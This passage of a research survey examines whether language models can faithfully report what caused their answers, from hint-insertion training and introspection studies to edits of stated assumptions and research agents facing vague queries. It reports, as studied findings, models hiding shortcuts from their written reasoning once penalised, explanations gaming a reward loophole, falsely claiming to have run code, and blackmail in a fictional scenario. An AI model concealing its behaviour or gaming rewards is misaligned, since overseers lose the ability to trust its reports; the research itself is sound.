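1. Put the original question to the model and record its answer.
2. Insert a word or a hint, ask again in a separate conversation, and record whether the answer changes.
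3. In a new conversation, show the model the altered question with its answer, and sample 16 explanations of that answer.
4. Record whether each explanation mentions the inserted text.
5. Give an explanation a reward of 1 if it mentions text that changed the answer or omits text that didn't. Otherwise give it 0.
6. Adjust the model to make the better-rewarded explanations more likely.

The last step compares each explanation with the other 15:

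advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If the inserted word changed the answer and 4 of the 16 explanations mention it, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Those four explanations each get an advantage of 1.73, and the other twelve each get −0.58. If none of the 16 mentions the word, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. This would be a problem for a model whose explanations never mention which country it assumed.

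Cheah and colleagues trained two small models on questions with inserted text, either a random word or someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They balanced the data so that half the insertions changed the answer. A model that always or never mentions the inserted text therefore earns an average reward of only 0.5. The table gives Phi-CCT scores on new questions from the training tasks and on two tasks not used in training.

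| Inserted text | Model | Training tasks, before | Training tasks, after | Unseen tasks, before | Unseen tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The training carried over to unseen tasks when the inserted text was an opinion, but hardly at all when it was a random word. Opinions follow a few fixed patterns, which a model can learn to recognise. A default reading has no wording to recognise, which makes it more like the random words in this respect. Training on one kind of insertion also helped little with the other. The largest sign of transfer was a score of 0.178 for Llama, but the paper's text attributes it to one kind of training and its results table to the other.

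Cheah and colleagues trained other copies of the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether the inserted text had changed their answer. These copies got much better at answering this question, but when explaining their answers, they still tended to omit the text or deny that it had any effect.

The reward has a loophole, because an explanation can earn it by mentioning a word without treating that word as a cause. One question asked what Remy, who was in a hurry to give directions, would want to do next. Llama changed its answer when the researchers added the odd adverb "tutorially" to one of the options. After training, its explanation listed organising the directions in a "tutorially" fashion among the things Remy wouldn't worry about. That explanation earned the full reward, although it didn't attribute the answer to the word. A report on the rent question could likewise earn the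 reward by mentioning the United States without stating that the reply assumed it.

The influence labels also came from the model before training. Training can change a model's answers, and Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from answers moving towards the old labels rather than from better disclosure.

### Preferences that no prompt contains

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested reports about something that, like a default reading, comes from training and not from the prompt. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences by training them on the choices of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each pair of options differed on five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight *ω* between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher score:

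score = Σᵢ ωᵢ oᵢ

Here *oᵢ* is the option's value on attribute *i*. A weight of −80 on floor area would make Macbeth prefer small flats. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then used 5,000 new choices to work out the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

As with an unstated default, the prompt contained nothing the models could quote as the cause of their choices. The weights were random, so the models couldn't guess them from what most people like. They also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, which weren't in the conversation.

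Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also used 100 new characters to test preferences the models already had. The table shows how strongly the reported weights correlated with the weights behind the choices.

| Preferences | Model's training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | None (the original model, as a control) | 0.10 | −0.01 |
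| New | Choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| New | Choices and correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing | Choices only | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing | Choices and correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models could already report the new preferences moderately well, and practice brought them close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people choosing homes. The improvement on existing preferences is more useful for understanding defaults, because nobody had implanted those preferences for the experiment. It is also harder to interpret, because an outsider could guess that most people want a bright flat, and Plunkett and colleagues didn't compare these reports with an observer's.

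They don't claim that the models were introspecting. Learning to choose small flats may also have taught a model to describe itself as preferring them, without it examining its own state. A weight also describes a tendency over many choices, so reporting it is more like naming a default reading than the reading behind a particular reply.

### Causes found in real conversations

Inserted hints and random preferences are easy to check, but they differ from most of what users ask about. Karvonen and colleagues therefore built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to look for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and then search for its cause.

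1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, several times each.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out something unexpected.
3. An agent edits the prompt in different ways, typically 5 to 15, and reruns the model after each edit to see how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge checks how well the results support the agent's explanation.

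In one case, a user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked for a short story about two of them, without saying which two. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Like the shoppers choosing stockings, the model gave a plausible reason and left out the effect of position.

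Each investigation yields yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether moving the show would change how often the model picks it. Edits that made no difference are useful too, because the agent had thought them promising enough to try. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Claude investigated the smaller model for about 90 cents per investigation, or $26,000 in total. The larger model investigated itself, so its improvement couldn't have come from copying a stronger model.

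The training also helped the models report whether planted hints had mattered, which it had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" almost every time when asked whether removing a hint would change its answer. After training, when the hint was the user's opinion about a moral dilemma, it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the hint had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. On general knowledge questions, the rates were 83% and 53%. The larger model became better at ranking cases where the hint had mattered above those where it hadn't, but it still said "yes" too rarely. When the hint had mattered, it said "yes" in only 11% of cases on moral dilemmas and 45% on general knowledge questions. On new CHIVE questions, both models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations.

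This skill has little direct use, since anyone who can name the edit can test it. Users need the model to name the cause on its own. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained models on the full explanations from the investigations, then asked them why they had given a particular answer. The table shows how often the models named the hint as the cause.

| Model | Hint | When the hint mattered, before → after | When it didn't, before → after |
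|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 1% → 84% | 1% → 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | Knowledge question | 9% → 59% | 1% → 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 0% → 61% | 0% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Knowledge question | 38% → 70% | 3% → 29% |

Only the larger model clearly improved. Its overall accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68, compared with 0.64 for Claude. Most of the gain came from the opinion hints. On the knowledge questions, it correctly reported using many more hints, but it also reported using far more hints that hadn't affected its answer. The smaller model went from almost never reporting that the hint had affected its answer to reporting it whether or not it had, so its accuracy stayed near 0.5. In the cases where the hint did matter, its reporting rate rose from 1% to 84%, so testing only those cases would have made the training look successful.

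On the CHIVE questions, the trained models' explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones. The explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, and the stronger models could already predict well from the conversation alone. Mayne and colleagues had found that explanations helped with all 18 of their models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Mayne and colleagues asked about simple decisions on structured records. The rent question is closer to the messy prompts in CHIVE.

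When an investigation had found a single clear trigger, the trained models also named it more often than before training, which is encouraging. Karvonen and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because the same process produced both the training data and the test.

### Whether the model has an advantage over an outsider

This training might teach a model to consult its own state, or just teach it what usually affects its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested this using Binder and colleagues' method. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 questions about Qwen, then did the same with questions about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

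In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) had found the opposite with the same pair of models. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether each hint would change Qwen's most likely answer. Qwen predicted this better than the other models did.

Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none in a hint test with two other models. Or it may take more data to appear on varied tasks. A model first has to learn how it generally behaves, which is quick when every question concerns a hint but slow when the questions cover many kinds of behaviour. Until then, the training may not bring out anything that only the model could know.

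*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports an apparently large advantage on varied tasks. Its researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role that answers questions about what the assistant did. The observer runs on the same weights as the assistant, so it can draw on the computations that produced the reply. In part of the training, the researchers put a trait in the system prompt, such as talking like a pirate, then hid the prompt so the observer had to work out the trait from the reply. A later stage used CHIVE-style edits.

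The researchers tested whether the observer could recognise behaviour such as changing a moral judgement to please the user or falsely claiming to have run some code. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the observer gives a higher score to a random case with the behaviour than to a random case without it. Guessing at random would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Who judged the assistant's behaviour | AUROC |
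|---|---|
| Observer sharing the assistant's weights | 0.907 |
| More capable outside model, reading the transcript without this training | 0.828 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the same data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the same data | 0.647 |

The paper takes the gap between the observer and the last two models as evidence of privileged access. But both models did much worse than an outsider without the training, so their scores may be low partly because they were poor at the task or learned little from the data. The observer's lead of 0.08 over the stronger outsider is a more cautious estimate of the advantage, though that outsider lacked the training. The researchers leave open whether the observer reports internal states or has only learned to model the assistant's behaviour.

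The effect on the assistant itself may matter more in practice, because users can't normally question a separate observer. When the researchers put the same questions directly to the assistant, its score rose from 0.776 to 0.892 after the training, although only the observer had practised answering them. Part of this gain may have arisen because the changed assistant gave new replies in which misbehaviour was easier to spot. That probably explains little of it, since the outside model's score rose only from 0.828 to 0.848. All these tests used yes-or-no questions, and nobody checked the observer's answers to open questions such as "What did you assume?"

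### Explanations that follow later changes

Even a correct report can go out of date when the developer trains the model further. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, asked whether a model that has learned to explain its old behaviour will go on giving the old explanations. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered questions with and without a cue, such as a hint, and trained it to state whether removing the cue would change its answer. To keep its behaviour from drifting too far, they added a penalty:

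loss = error in explanations + λ × divergence from the original model's answers

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Even with the penalty, training changed some of the model's answers. Suppose the original model chose A with the hint and B without it, but the trained model chooses B both times. The training data taught the model to report that removing the hint would change its answer, which is no longer true.

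When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints on knowledge questions, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, where the cue was a description of the user's role. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues think this depends on how closely the training labels match the model's current behaviour. When they set the agreement rate directly, explanations followed the new behaviour at 70% agreement but became inaccurate at 60%. But the effect also appeared when all the labels came from a Llama model whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time, though accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. An experiment with different learning rates also went against the hypothesis, so agreement can't be the whole explanation.

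The explanations also covered behaviour that the model learned during training. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to questions about made-up subjects without showing it any explanations for them. It correctly described a hint's effect for 90.5% of these questions and 79.8% of similar ones it had never seen. In another test, they added examples of warm, empathetic replies, which are known to make models more sycophantic, and the model's explanations changed along with its behaviour.

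There is some evidence that the reports and the behaviour have the same origin. Guo and colleagues copied activations from one question into another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 across parts of the model, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Li's standard for introspection requires this kind of link, in which a change in the behaviour brings a change in the description.

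Each model in this study learned about only one kind of cue. The method also needs some examples in which the cue changes the answer and some in which it doesn't. Adding "in Scotland" to the rent question would change nearly every reply, so a model trained only on edits like this would learn to report that naming a country always changes its answer.

### How training can make reports worse

The smaller CHIVE model learned to report being influenced by hints that had no effect. Training can also teach a model not to mention something it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but it didn't necessarily take fewer, because the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them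 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same could happen with reports of assumptions. A user in Leeds may give a reply a low rating because it ends with "I assumed you were in the United States". If the developer trains on such ratings, the model will improve them whether it stops making the assumption or only stops reporting it, and the second is easier to learn. The user would then get the same answer for the United States without the warning. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant because the assistant could similarly learn to evade the observer.

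Cheah and colleagues' reward avoids this problem, since hiding an influence that the tester has measured doesn't raise a model's score. A milder side effect was that explanations became shorter, especially when the model judged that the inserted text hadn't mattered. This happened because a brief explanation is less likely to mention something by mistake. A model trained this way might name the country correctly but leave out other assumptions the user would have wanted to know about.

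### A proposed training set for vague instructions

None of these studies trained a model to report how it had read a vague instruction. A developer could combine their methods to do so, although nobody appears to have tried. The data could be questions with one gap each, together with their clarified versions. A thousand questions in five versions, with 20 replies to each version, would require 100,000 replies. The developer would not need an agent to search for causes, because they would already know where each gap was.

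The developer would label each reply to a vague question by comparing it with the replies to the clarified versions, then confirm the labels with counterfactual tests. Since most replies follow the default reading, the developer should select equal numbers of replies that follow it and replies that don't. Otherwise, a model could get most of the reward by always naming the United States as its assumption.

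Some of the data should come from copies of the model with different defaults. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues do something similar in *Introspection Adapters*. They implant known behaviours in copies of a model, such as downplaying medical problems, and use each copy, paired with its behaviour, as a labelled example. For the rent question, one copy could learn to assume Scotland and another California. If the developer assigned these defaults at random, as Plunkett and colleagues did with their weights, the model couldn't work out the right report from general knowledge about assistants.

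| Instruction | Model | Reply | Report to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent question, no country | Original | American rules | Assumed the United States |
| Rent question, no country | Original | General advice | Assumed no particular country |
| Rent question, "in England" | Original | English rules | The user named England |
| Rent question, no country | Copy that assumes Scotland | Three months | Assumed Scotland |

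The developer would reward only the report, with a penalty to keep the replies close to the original model's. They should also replace the labels periodically, because even a small drift in the replies could make some labels wrong. To test whether the skill carries over to other gaps in instructions, they could train the model on gaps about country and audience and test it on gaps about scope. A second model trained on the same records would show whether the first has any advantage in reporting on itself.

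The main weakness of this plan is that most of its labels come from replies that reveal which reading the model followed. The model could earn the reward by rereading its reply, as the housing adviser could with Form 4A. Replies such as "about three months" would prevent this, but the developer would have to label them by swapping countries in the activations, which is slower and less reliable. It would make sense to save most of these replies for the final test. If the model did no better on them than the second model, it would probably have learned only to read its own answers carefully. Its reports would still help a tenant in Leeds who hadn't noticed that the answer described American law.

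## Having the model state its reading before it answers

When a model answers the rent question, a sentence such as "I assume you rent in the United States" can affect the answer only if it comes before it, because the model processes the sentence while writing everything that follows. A developer could therefore have the model name a country and then answer for that country. This won't show what the model would have assumed otherwise, but a tenant mainly needs to know whether the answer is for the country named.

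Stating the reading first doesn't guarantee that it influences the answer. A model inclined to give American rules may write "United States" and then give American rules because of the same inclination. The stated reading would match the answer, but the answer would have been the same without it.

### Replacing the stated assumption

A tester can check this by editing the line.

1. Ask the rent question, and have the model name the country it will assume before it answers.
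2. Stop the model after that line and replace the country with another.
3. Let the model continue, and count how often the answer follows the new country.
4. As controls, reword the line without changing the country, and delete it altogether.

The table shows invented results for 20 runs of each version.

| Line before the answer | American rules | Scottish rules | General answer |
|---|---|---|---|
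| The model's own, naming the United States | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Reworded, still the United States | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Replaced with Scotland | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| Deleted | 16 | 0 | 4 |

The answer agrees with the model's own line in 18 of 20 runs, but this is weak evidence that the line affects the answer, because 16 of 20 answers are American without it. The third row shows clearly that the line has an effect, because editing it to name Scotland raises the number of Scottish answers from 0 to 13. But in five runs the answer still gives American rules, and a reader who trusted the line would take them for Scottish law.

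The test measures whether the answer depends on the line. It doesn't explain why the model wrote "United States" in the first place.

### What happens when researchers edit a model's reasoning

Researchers first ran tests like this on written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether its answer changed. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and picked the closest option below it, 4.67%.

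The model relied on its reasoning much more for algebra problems than for school science questions. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. It also raised accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%, while accuracy on the easiest science questions was 96% with or without it. The rent question is more like the science questions, since a model can give American rules without first writing that it assumes they apply.

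More recent work tests shorter, more structured statements. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 open models fill in a structure, such as a marking checklist, before giving a decision, such as a student's mark. The completed structure fully determined the right decision. They measured how often the decision followed from the model's own structure, and how often it did so both before and after the structure was edited. The table shows results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B.

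| Task | Structure | Follows the model's own | Follows both the model's own and the edited one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers | Checklist | 83% | 70% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to sub-questions | 45% | 10% |
| Checking claims about tables | Database query | 66% | 56% |
| Predicting a program's output | Step-by-step trace | 74% | 16% |

In the invented rent example, the first figure would be 90%. If 12 of the 13 runs that followed the edit had also followed the original line, the second figure would be 60%.

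The gap between the two measures averaged about 18 to 23 percentage points across all 12 models on three of the four tasks. It tended to be large when a model could solve the task without the structure. For example, Qwen3-235B could work out a program's output from the code itself, so it could ignore an altered trace. Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected it. A tenant who corrects "United States" to "England" may therefore not get an answer that reflects the change.

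Telling models that the edited structure took priority had mixed results. It helped Qwen3-8B with marking but made it worse at checking facts. Training the model to follow edits raised its score on both measures together from 52% to 73% for marking but didn't help with fact-checking. Having the models pass the structure to a program that computed the decision was more effective, reducing the gap to less than 3 percentage points in most cases. For the rent question, a developer could have the model pass the stated country to a tool that retrieves only that country's law.

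In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested models that reason at length before answering. They started each model's reasoning with a plausible but flawed argument for a different answer and let the model continue. To count as faithful, the output had to be coherent both with and without the added argument, and the argument had to change either the reasoning's conclusion or the answer. Across twelve open models, 49.7% of cases failed this standard. The pass rate was 70% for legal questions, 28% for mathematics and 24% for code. In many failures, the model moved away from the added argument without pointing out what was wrong with it.

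None of these studies edited a stated reading of a vague instruction. In most of their tasks, the input supported a particular answer, which gave the model a reason to reject the edit. Nothing in the rent question contradicts "Scotland", so a model may be more likely to follow that edit. Researchers' prompts suggest that a model's defaults can still interfere. In *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026), the prompt for answering under a stated assumption includes two instructions not to give the most famous answer instead.

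### When an edit has no effect

Even if editing the line doesn't change the answer, the original line may still have influenced it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences, such as expressions of doubt, into models' reasoning to discourage them from blackmailing someone in a fictional scenario. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other contexts barely affected the decision. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

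For the rent question, a tester should therefore sample the model's opening line many times and use one that names another country. If Scotland never appears in the samples, the tester can use another country that does, or write the line by hand in the model's usual wording.

The model may also return to its original assumption later. Macar and colleagues found that an idea often reappeared after they removed it, so they kept resampling until it was gone from the rest of the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) similarly reports that models can recover the right answer from other steps after researchers alter an important one. If a model's reasoning mentions "state law" and "30 days" as well as the United States, changing only the country leaves two clues to the original reading.

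An assumption may not appear in any single sentence. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that was influenced by a hint but never mentioned it, and gave parts of that reasoning to the same model without the hint. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. An unstated assumption about the country could likewise affect which facts the model recalls, and editing the model's opening line would miss this.

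Commercial models are harder to test because their interfaces often check that nobody has altered the reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the altered reasoning in the conversation instead, models often treated it as something the user had written. A statement in the visible reply is easier to edit, as long as the interface lets the tester write the beginning of the reply.

### Research agents that state assumptions

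Stating a reading first should be most useful before a long task. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied what research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations, do when a query leaves something out. The study began by collecting two weeks of queries from three junior researchers. In 176 of the 203 cases where they reworded a query, the final version contained information missing from the first. The missing information was usually scope (45%), technical terms (37%) or preferences about the answer (33%), and some queries lacked more than one of these.

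Wen and colleagues then built a test, UNDERSPEC-DR, by removing the same kinds of information from detailed queries in three benchmarks. They removed the scope or the preferences, replaced technical terms with general words, or did all three. Three agents answered the original and altered queries, and a judge model scored both answers on how well they met the needs expressed in the original query.

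Removing all three kinds of information lowered average scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. Citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before, but the reports often answered a different question. One query asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients whose tonsils had been removed. Without the mention of surgery, the agent DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

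Another model labeled each agent's response as *ask* (the agent asked for clarification), *assume* (it stated an assumption and continued), or *unaware* (it showed no sign of noticing the gap). These labels matched human ones almost perfectly on a sample of 192 responses. The table gives the results for queries stripped of all three kinds of information.

| Agent | Benchmark | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
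|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu-8B | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
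| Tongyi-DR | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

The agents were mostly unaware in eight of the nine rows. GPT-5.4 asked more often than the other two, but in fewer than one in five cases.

In three of the four conditions, quality fell further when the agent stated an assumption than when it didn't notice a gap. The agents chose when to state assumptions, so this doesn't show that doing so is harmful. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps agents missed may have been easy to fill, while the ones they noticed may have left more doubt about what the user wanted.

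An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that 80 stripped queries have mild gaps and 20 have severe ones. A mild gap costs 10 points and a severe one costs 40, whether or not the agent states an assumption. If the agent states one for 10 of the mild cases and 15 of the severe ones, the average losses are:

with a stated assumption: (10 × 10 + 15 × 40) / 25 = 28 points

without one: (70 × 10 + 5 × 40) / 75 = 12 points

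Stating the assumption appears to make results 16 points worse, although it has no effect. The real comparison also pools agents and benchmarks with very different rates of stated assumptions, which could distort the result in either direction. A fairer experiment would give each agent the same query many times and, in a random half of the runs, tell it to state its assumptions.

The scores also don't measure the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that it lets the user notice a mistake. When "a fungus" replaced the species *Duddingtonia flagrans* in one query, DR Tulu stated that it would cover two kinds of system. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25 because stating an interpretation couldn't restore the missing name, but the statement could have prompted the user to supply it.

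Wen and colleagues didn't test whether agents followed the assumptions they stated. An agent could say it would cover only European studies, search without that limit and still count as having made an assumption. A tester could change "European" to "American" in the stated assumption before the first search and see whether the search terms and the report change.

### Assumptions taken from the output

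A separate program can also check the finished output for assumptions, so the user doesn't have to rely on the model's statement. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) built Astrogator, which does this for Ansible, a language for setting up computers remotely. It compares the generated code with a *formal query*, a precise version of the request that the user can read and approve.

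Councilman and colleagues give "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" as an example of a vague instruction. It could mean copying the file within the remote machine, or transferring it between that machine and the one that controls it. They meant the first, but all six models they tried wrote code that copied the file from the controlling machine to the remote one. The formal query has to specify where the file starts and ends up, so a user who approves it confirms which reading they meant.

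Astrogator then works out what the code needs before it runs and what it changes. It lists anything that isn't in the formal query as an extra assumption or action. For a request to download a project with the program Git, one version of the code might rely on Git already being installed, while another installs it. Both satisfy the request, but the first fails on a machine without Git, and the second makes a change the user may not want.

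On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. Those figures don't measure how well Astrogator lists assumptions, because the evaluation accepted any program that satisfied the formal query, whatever else the program assumed. Astrogator also relies on handwritten descriptions of Ansible's commands and can miss details they leave out.

The list shows what the code assumes but not why the model wrote it that way. For the rent question, a program could look up which jurisdictions fit the notice period, form and limit in a reply, much as the comparison with clarified versions does. It would flag a reply that names England as its reading and then gives American rules, but it couldn't tell which country "about three months" refers to.

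Some assumptions need checking before the model acts. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes an agent that is asked to "handle" payment requests and simply pays them. The paper's system checks whether the user's request and the earlier steps support each action, and whether they leave room for another interpretation. Compared with simply asking a model to judge the actions, the system reduced the error rate on unwanted actions from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another. These figures also cover wrong tools and wrong details, such as a wrong amount, so they don't show how well the system detects unsupported readings alone.

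### When to ask, accept or rerun

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice between asking and answering as a comparison of expected values. The model should ask if the improvement it expects from the user's reply outweighs the burden of asking. It should also consider whether the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards.

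All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the person asking about rent is in the United States. An answer for the right country is worth 1 and one for the wrong country is worth 0. Each question the user has to answer, or correction they have to make, subtracts 0.1. The user notices a wrong country 90% of the time if the model states which country it assumed, and 30% of the time if it doesn't. In the last column, the user is a landlord, and the model also sends the tenant a notice that can't be withdrawn. Sending a notice under the wrong law subtracts 5.

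| What the model does | Answers only | Also sends the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the United States without stating it | 0.85 | −0.20 |
| States that it assumes the United States | 0.96 | −0.20 |
| Asks which country applies | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The 0.96 comes from 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1). Stating the assumption is the best option when the model only answers, because the user can easily correct a wrong assumption. If the model also sends the notice, a correction comes too late, so it should ask first.

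The second row depends on the answer following the stated country. If a reply names England and gives American rules, the user has no reason to correct it. If the chance of noticing a mistake fell back to 30%, the value would drop to 0.85, and asking would be better in both columns. A developer should therefore run the edit test before relying on stated assumptions, and repeat it for each new version of the model. Running four versions of one question 20 times each takes 80 replies.

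Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method also asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers. In a separate test on household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. With ordinary prompting, GPT-5.4-mini tended to ask fewer questions when given more time to reason, so a developer can't rely on longer reasoning to make a model ask questions.

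The main options and their costs are as follows.

| Option | When to use it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | A mistake would be hard to undo, or no reading is clearly more likely | A delay and an extra message, and the user may not know the answer |
| Answer for several readings | There are only a few and each answer is short | A longer reply, perhaps with readings nobody intended |
| Accept a stated assumption | It is correct, the answer visibly follows it and a mistake would be cheap | A moment's reading, and the risk of other assumptions that the model didn't state |
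| Rerun with the assumption in the instruction | The assumption is wrong, or it is right but a mistake would be serious | A second reply, or a second round of research |

A clarifying question is worth asking only if the model can use the reply. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) points out that a user's question may have several correct answers, and a particular model may be able to produce only one of them. If a model can answer only about American tenancy law, asking which country the user means won't help it answer for Scotland, though the model could use the reply to decide when to decline.

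Saparina and Lapata trained a small model to give up to five readings, each with its own answer. Human raters judged about 90% of the readings to be compatible with the model's answers. In some of the other cases, the model stated a valid reading and then wrote a database query that didn't follow it. The model also tended to offer extra readings of clear questions. Saparina and Lapata suggest that a clarifying question may work better when there are more than five readings.

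A tenant in Leeds who sees "Assuming you rent in the United States" should add "in England" to the question and ask it in a new conversation, where the American answer can't influence the next one. Rerunning a question like this takes little computation, but rerunning a research agent takes much more. In Wen and colleagues' tests, an agent could use up to 15 searches and other tool calls per query. It is therefore better to show the user an agent's assumptions before the first search than in the finished report.
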